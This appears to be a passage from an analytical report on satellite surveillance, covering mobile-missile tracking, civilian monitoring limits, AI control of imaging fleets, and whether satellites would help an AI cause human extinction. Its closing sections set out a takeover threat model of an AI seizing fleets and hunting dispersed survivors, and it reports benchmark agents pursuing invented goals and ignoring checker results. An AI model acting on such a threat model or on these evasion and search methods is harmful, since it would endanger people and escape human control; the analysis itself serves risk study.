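- **Flat panels weaken the echo.** A cover with slightly sloping sides reflects most of the radar pulse away from the satellite. The satellite then has to be closer to detect the truck, so the fleet has to be larger.

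The table gives Li's estimates for the third weakness. Radar cross-section measures how strongly an object reflects radar, expressed as an area.

| Truck's radar cross-section | Detection range | Satellites needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m² | 2,800 km | 21 |
| 2 m² | 1,970 km | 50 |
| 0.2 m² | 1,310 km | 200 |
| 0.01 m² | 1,033 km | 2,139 |

The last row is a theoretical limit that a real truck would be unlikely to reach, partly because its front is hard to cover. Li also assumed the satellites' power stayed the same, but more powerful radars could make up some of the difference.

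Li's results suggest that driving around is not enough to protect missiles. If the United States knew where a truck was before launching, and its warheads took 14 minutes to arrive, it would need only 2 to 4 warheads to cover everywhere the truck could reach at 20 kilometres an hour, and 8 to 16 at 40. With about 20 such missiles, China couldn't rely on any surviving. Li therefore recommended moving them occasionally in peacetime, in cloudy weather and along sheltered roads, so that the United States wouldn't know their locations to begin with.

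In *Hide and Seek*, a 2021 MIT thesis, MacDonald simulated several radar fleets and similarly concluded that tracking launchers would take at least 50 satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars in total, and that the other side could defeat the system with cheap or already available countermeasures.

### Cheaper satellites and disguised trucks

Small commercial radar satellites seem to weaken the argument that continuous watch would be too expensive. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that keeping a place within reach of radar 75 per cent of the time would take 88 large satellites for 1-metre images, or 300 for 10-centimetre images, at about $1 billion each. ICEYE's small satellites cost $5 million to $10 million each. Fetter and Sankaran conclude that hundreds or thousands of small radars could provide persistent coverage.

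Each small radar covers about a hundredth of the area a large one could. A hundred small radars would cost $500 million to $1 billion, so their cost per square kilometre is about the same as a large radar's, or perhaps half as much. Their main advantage is that they can be spread out, which shortens the gaps between observations. However, their small antennas make it harder to detect slow vehicles.

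Neither cheap satellites nor better AI can easily overcome a good disguise. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a missile launcher that looked exactly like an ordinary articulated lorry. Fetter and Sankaran argue that even the sharpest satellite pictures could not have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of other lorries on Soviet roads. A country may also save its best decoys and disguises for a crisis, so an attacker couldn't test its detection programs on them beforehand. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) points out that mobile missiles and the methods for finding them evolve in response to each other.

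On this evidence, satellites alone probably can't follow a well-hidden missile force in 2026. Lieber and Press could still be right that combining satellites with drones, intercepted signals and other sources makes hiding much riskier than it was in 1991. Satellites can also be dangerous without continuous tracking. Fetter and Sankaran warn that if a country sees its enemy preparing to move missiles out of their bases, it may be tempted to attack before the missiles leave.

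### What applies to civilian activity

The search area for a civilian target, such as a lorry carrying illegally cut timber, grows as fast as the area for a missile launcher. The same trees and buildings block the view, even if the driver isn't trying to hide. Most of Li's figures for radar-deflecting panels do not apply, since few civilians would fit such panels. But an ordinary lorry is hard to follow even without a disguise, because it looks like all the others.

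Scale is a much greater obstacle for civilian tracking. The military studies involve a few dozen launchers in one country, while the world has more than a billion motor vehicles. The Congressional Budget Office found that, under its most cautious assumptions, one of the smaller radars it considered could watch about 7,000 square kilometres of North Korea at 10-second intervals. Watching all land that way would take about 21,000 such radars over land at any moment. Since most would be over the sea, more than 70,000 would have to be in orbit. Their batteries couldn't run the radars continuously, so even more would be needed.

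People on foot would be even harder to track. Under favourable assumptions, the Office expected its radars to detect vehicles moving at 4 metres a second or faster. But people walk at about 1.4 metres a second and return a much weaker echo than a truck. Even the sharpest optical pictures now on sale are too coarse to tell one person from another.

Most civilian uses require much less than a military attack does. An attacker has to locate nearly every missile at the same moment, while an inspector looking for illegal mines can miss some and find others a week late. With looks every 15 minutes, an inspector could see lorries arriving at a known mine and count them, even without knowing where they went next. People who want to live or work somewhere eventually have to stop moving. A group could walk through a forest for three days without any satellite following it, but if it then cleared a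 hectare to grow food, the clearing would be visible for months.

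## What an AI in control of satellites could monitor

Companies point their sharpest cameras at the places customers pay to see, and people still check many of the results. An AI that controlled the satellites could photograph anything that looked new, even in remote places, and analyze every image as it arrived. How much more it would notice depends on which satellites it controlled and on physical limits that better software can't change.

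### Three degrees of control

An AI could buy pictures like any other customer, direct one operator's satellites and archive, or direct several operators' fleets together.

An AI could already get most of the broad-area view as a customer. The Doves photograph nearly all land regardless of who is paying, so an AI with access to their daily pictures could run its own change-detection program on all of them, which no public alert system does. It could also order close-up pictures from many sellers at once. SkyFi, a US company, sells pictures from more than 50 commercial providers on one platform, according to CPM Defence Network's *SkyFi* (2026).

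Money would soon limit how much the AI could monitor. Airbus charges in the low hundreds of dollars for a picture, according to CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026), a magazine article about journalists' use of satellite images. In the earlier filtering example, about 3,000 false alarms a day still needed a sharp picture, which would cost $600,000 a day at $200 each. Real but ordinary changes, such as ploughing and logging, could add hundreds of thousands of places to check.

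Customers also have to wait for paperwork. Kate van Dam, SkyFi's head of government business, told CPM Defence Network that purchasing rules, security certification, licence terms and separate contracts with each provider are often what slows armed forces down, rather than the satellite. An AI could finish its own paperwork in seconds but would still have to wait for the seller to finish theirs.

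An AI that directed one operator's satellites could choose what to photograph regardless of customer orders. At Planet, it could detect a change in Dove images and take a closer look with SkySats or Pelicans, sometimes on the same day. It could use pictures hours before customers receive them, and see those that the company withholds. At Vantor, it would have no daily scan of all land, but it could point the sharpest cameras wherever it chose. In 43 days, it could sweep all land at the best resolution and get a recent, sharp picture of every place that was free of cloud when photographed. The commercial archives lack such a collection. Neither company has a radar fleet, so cloud could still hide places in the wet tropics for weeks.

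Directing several fleets would help an AI most in seeing through cloud and darkness. By the earlier estimate, about 250 small radar satellites could image all land every day with 3-metre detail. ICEYE had launched more than 60 by the end of 2025. If they all still worked and did nothing else, they could cover all land about every four days in any weather. This would probably earn little, since few customers want pictures of empty land.

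Sharp optical pictures would also come more often. If all the other operators together had twice Vantor's capacity, which is only a guess, the combined fleets could photograph all land in about 14 days under clear skies, compared with 43 for Vantor alone. Watching continuously would still take thousands more satellites.

No single company or government controls that many fleets, and ownership is spreading. *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) describes five radar satellites with 25-centimetre detail that belong to Space42, a company in the United Arab Emirates. Pakistan added five imaging satellites in 16 months, all launched on Chinese rockets. The more fleets an AI directed, the more companies and governments would have a say in how it used them.

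### How well AI plans observations

A satellite that tilts its camera has to choose between targets, because turning takes time and each pass lasts only minutes. A planner may have to fit nearly 2,000 requests into a 12-hour schedule for two dozen satellites. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested five AI agent systems on such problems in *AstroAgentBench*. Each system was a language model with tools for writing and running code.

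The researchers reserved 35 cases for the test, five for each of seven kinds of task. Each agent had two hours on an eight-core computer and had to write its own planning program. A separate program checked whether the satellites could see their targets, turn in time and stay within their energy limits. Invalid plans scored zero. The table compares the best agent on five of the tasks with the best specialised programs, or solvers. Higher scores are better.

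| Task | Best agent | Best solver |
|---|---|---|
| Design a constellation with short revisit intervals | 76.5 | 71.0 |
| Share out antenna time among deep-space missions | 69.5 | 61.6 |
| Schedule observations by satellites that tilt | 72.9 | 76.0 |
| Cover a whole region | 73.2 | 86.4 |
| Take matching pairs of pictures for 3D views | 68.9 | 96.1 |

Three systems share these top scores, and small differences mean little because each task had only five cases. Two of the systems produced valid plans for all 35 cases, while the weakest did so for 23.

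Covering a region is the task most like broad-area monitoring, and the agents fell well short on it. They had three days and 6 to 12 satellites to cover more than 10,000 small cells of ground. Some failures on other tasks came from misunderstanding the task. When planning 3D pictures, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes planned for a goal it had made up. OpenCode with MiniMax M2.7 sometimes relied on its own simulation even after the checking program's results had contradicted it.

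The scores probably understate what AI can do in December 2026, because newer models are considerably more capable. An AI running a fleet could also use the specialised solvers, as human planners do, instead of writing a new one in two hours.

Language models can also improve the solvers that schedule satellite observations. *Large Language Model-Assisted Adaptive Heuristic Search for Agile Earth Observation Satellite Scheduling* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines a language model with ant colony search, which builds many schedules and favours choices that worked well in earlier ones. The language model writes a rule that scores candidates for the next observation, and it proposes changes to the rule twice during the search. The program keeps a change only if it produces better schedules in paired trials.

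In six simulated one-day problems with three satellites and 50 to 200 tasks, one scheduling method raised the total value of the observations by 4.3 to 9.6 per cent over the best of five standard search methods. The gain was larger when many tasks competed for the same satellite passes. The comparison did not include the specialised solvers that big operators may use, so the gain in practice could be smaller.

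Even if an AI fitted 10 per cent more photography into each day, the share of land that Vantor can photograph daily at its best resolution would rise only from 2.3 to 2.5 per cent. The AI would gain far more by choosing different targets.

### Decisions made on board

Satellites usually send their pictures to the ground before anyone interprets them. *Beyond Detection*, by Mousist, Delgado de Robles Martín and colleagues (2026), attributes delays in disaster monitoring to limited radio capacity, the computing needed to analyse every scene, and the time people take to arrange new pictures. Their team at Thales Alenia Space in Spain designed a group of AI agents that could do much of this work in orbit.

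An early-warning agent checks an ordinary colour picture for possible signs of a fire or flood. A specialist agent then analyses only the suspicious scenes in more detail, using infrared bands for fires. A decision agent weighs the reports and issues an alert. The team tested the system with Sentinel-2 pictures on a ground-based engineering model of a computer that is now in orbit. Screening out harmless scenes early saved a lot of computing. However, a separate program coordinated the agents, so the test didn't show how well satellites could coordinate among themselves. SatNews (2026) reports that another company, Ubotica, has demonstrated onboard scheduling for watching ships.

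Hardware severely limits the AI that a satellite can run on board. According to *Satellite Intelligence* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), processors in orbit can have up to 100,000 times less computing power than servers on the ground, and nobody can upgrade them after launch. A small satellite typically has 10 to 50 watts for computing, and it spends about 30 minutes of each 90-minute orbit in the Earth's shadow, running on batteries. The early-warning agent uses a small model with 2 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits each. The model takes up about 1 gigabyte, which is all the memory some of the smallest satellites have.

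Onboard screening could still greatly reduce the load on the radio link. Lin and colleagues report that a satellite can reach a ground station only a few times a day, for up to about 10 minutes each time, and that small satellites usually send 30 to 100 megabits a second. A 10-minute contact at the faster rate carries 7.5 gigabytes, enough for about 1,400 square kilometres of uncompressed black-and-white pictures with half-metre pixels. If the satellite sent only the one hectare in a thousand that seemed to have changed, the same contact could cover changes across 1.4 million square kilometres, more than a WorldView Legion satellite photographs in a day.

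To screen images on board, a satellite must store older pictures for comparison. If it then sends down only one hectare in every 1,000, the ground receives no record of the other 999. An AI that later tried to work out when a road first appeared might find that the satellite had deleted the images showing it.

### Where AI would save time

An AI would have saved the most time at Yumen, where a lack of attention caused nearly all of the 15-month delay in finding the missile field. A program that checked every new picture for construction could probably have flagged the site within days or weeks, and an AI could then have ordered a sharp picture immediately.

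An AI would save very little time in detecting a new hut under the clouds of Borneo. It could choose the satellite passes with the best weather forecast, or order a sharp radar image if it already suspected something. But it couldn't photograph the site through cloud, get more detail from a 3-metre pixel or bring a satellite overhead any sooner.

An AI could generally remove the delays caused by having too few analysts, tasking satellites slowly and pointing cameras where customers want. It would still be limited by cloud, optics, the number of satellites and the capacity of their radio links. It could work around some of these limits, for example by using radar to see through cloud or screening images on board to reduce the data sent down, but overcoming them would take new hardware.

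The table gives rough estimates of what an AI could watch if it directed several of today's fleets.

| Activity | How well it could watch | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Large construction sites | Within days in clear weather, a week or two under cloud | Telling what the site is for |
| New roads | Within days in open country, longer under trees | Narrow tracks |
| Farming | Field by field through the season | Separating new farms from routine changes |
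| Ships | Often in port and near coasts, occasionally at sea | No daily images of the open ocean |
| Large camps | Within days in most places | Cloud, and counting people |
| Small groups | In part, if they build or clear land | Pixel size and false alarms |
| People indoors or under cover | Hardly at all | Roofs and trees |

Satellite pictures already help people track ships. According to CJR, the investigative group Bellingcat used Planet's frequent pictures to follow ships smuggling stolen grain, since such ships often hide or fake their positions on tracking systems. Reporters also used the EU's free Copernicus pictures to find tankers that were probably loading at Iran's Kharg Island. Both methods work best near coasts. A ship travelling at 37 kilometres an hour covers nearly 900 kilometres in a day, so a day after its last picture it could be anywhere in about 2.5 million square kilometres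 of open sea.

It is easier to find large camps and buildings than to tell what they are for. *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) describes a 2023 tool that maps destruction in Gaza using public European satellite images and sharper commercial ones. Without the sharper images, analysts struggle to tell what kind of building stood there or which weapon destroyed it. An AI would face the same problem. It might infer a building's purpose from fences, vehicles and power lines, or from records on the ground, but it would often be guessing.

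When people are indoors, an AI would see only the roof and perhaps a car outside. It could learn much more by combining satellite images with phone records or footage from cameras on the ground, but that would be a different kind of surveillance.

### How governments and companies withhold images

The Outer Space Treaty requires states to authorise and continually supervise private companies' activities in space, as Articles of War's *From Imagery to Targeting* (2026) explains. In the United States, a 1992 law lets the government restrict what licensed satellite companies distribute, a power known as shutter control.

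The US government has never formally used shutter control, because it found other ways to limit access. In 2001 it bought exclusive rights to IKONOS pictures of Afghanistan. A separate rule barred US companies from selling pictures of Israel with a resolution finer than 2 metres. According to KeepTrack, regulators later eased the limit to 40 centimetres, after acknowledging that twelve companies in eight countries already sold sharper pictures than the rule allowed.

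Planet tightened its restrictions in stages in 2026, after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. On 6 March, the company delayed new pictures of the Gulf region by four days. On 11 March, it extended the delay to 14 days and included all of Iran. On 4 April, it told customers that the US government had asked all satellite companies to withhold pictures indefinitely, and it backdated its own hold to 9 March. Vantor also restricted access, but told CJR that it was following its own policies and had received no explicit request.

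SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported that Planet restored access in early July. Кенер's *250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране* (2026) puts the number of reopened images at about 250,000. But access was only partly restored, according to Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026), which summarises a New York Times opinion piece from November. The restrictions had also covered Gaza and southern Lebanon, which are far from most US bases.

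The 250,000 pictures show that the satellites kept working, so an AI with access to Planet's archive could have watched the region the whole time. To prevent that, a government would have to restrict what the satellites photograph or who can use the archive, not only what the company sells.

A picture that is 14 days old is useless for following a truck but still good for finding a new building. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, told CJR that a two-week delay solves the problem of an enemy using pictures to choose targets. He suspected that the indefinite hold had more to do with embarrassing discoveries. US officials and members of Congress feared that Iran was using commercial pictures for targeting, although CJR found no evidence that it had used any from US companies.

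Other sources of satellite pictures weakened the hold. Kevin O'Connell, a former head of the US Office of Space Commerce, said Chinese and other competitors quickly offered pictures of the same places, according to Militarnyi. The Washington Post located 128 satellite pictures published by Iranian media and checked 109 of them against Sentinel-2 images. It found at least 228 damaged structures and pieces of equipment at 15 US military sites.

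Buying images elsewhere doesn't always get round a restriction. Kelevitch reports that by July 2026 the EU's export controls had delayed pictures of the Gulf of Oman after a US diplomatic protest. Space42 decides where to point its own radar satellites, but it makes them with the Finnish company ICEYE, which is subject to EU rules. The United States may also tighten its controls, as the House Intelligence Committee has asked for a new plan to regulate satellite companies that work with the government.

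### Ground stations and replacement satellites

An AI that directed the satellites would still need ground stations around the world to send commands and receive pictures, along with electricity, spare parts and someone or something to make repairs. Lin and colleagues note that a dense network of stations costs too much for small operators, so many rent time on other companies' stations.

An AI in control of imaging satellites would also depend on rockets to replace them. Planet's newest Pelican reached orbit in July on a SpaceX rocket, as Litwintschik notes. If launches stopped, the AI would first lose the daily scan, probably within about two years, because the Doves that provide it don't last as long as larger satellites. It could still look closely at chosen places, but it would have much less information about where to look.

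### Whether satellites make extinction easier

RAND's researchers began with the hypothesis that no scenario would show AI to be conclusively an extinction threat, because they thought people were too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed, as Vermeer explains in Scientific American. Their report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), examined nuclear weapons, pathogens and geoengineering. According to a passage quoted in The Sociable, they concluded that none of these would plausibly cause extinction unless someone was trying to, and that even then the attempt would face significant constraints. They also considered a combination of disasters, which would make extinction more likely.

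Being spread out protects people because a disaster in one place may not reach another, and because it is harder for anyone to know where everybody is. Satellites weaken only the second protection, which most people barely have, since censuses and building maps already show where they live. The exceptions are small, remote communities, which today's commercial operators have little reason to photograph closely.

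An AI in control of several satellite fleets could give much more attention to places that today's archives cover only patchily. It would probably notice a village with fields and a road within a year, even in a cloudy region. The argument that dispersed people would be safe because nobody could find them is therefore weaker than those archives might suggest.

But to cause extinction, an AI would have to find nearly everyone, a much higher standard than most monitoring has to meet. If there were 10,000 small communities and the AI noticed 99 per cent of them, it would still miss 100. It would also have to pick out signs of them from hundreds of thousands of ordinary changes a day, and it could hardly see people under cover.

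An AI could make up for some of these misses by watching for longer. Existential Risk Observatory argues that people who lost control to an AI would probably never regain it, so the AI could keep searching indefinitely. If a community had a 5 per cent chance of being noticed each month, independently of other months, the chance would rise to 95 per cent over five years. Waiting wouldn't help the AI find a community that the satellites can't see at all.

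A patient AI would also need factories, rockets and ground stations to keep its satellites working. An AI that could run these without people could build a much larger fleet. But if AISafety.info is right that such an AI's industry would eventually make the planet unlivable, it wouldn't need to find the survivors. Satellites would therefore matter most to an AI that could direct existing fleets but still relied on human industry, and that AI would have good reason to keep alive the people who ran it.

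A satellite image can reveal a village on a remote island, but an AI would still need a way to send something there or make people act. Existential Risk Observatory argues that an AI with political control over a population could cause mass killing even with simple technology, as governments have done in past genocides. The danger would then come from the AI's power over people and institutions on the ground, and satellites would add little except in places beyond that power.
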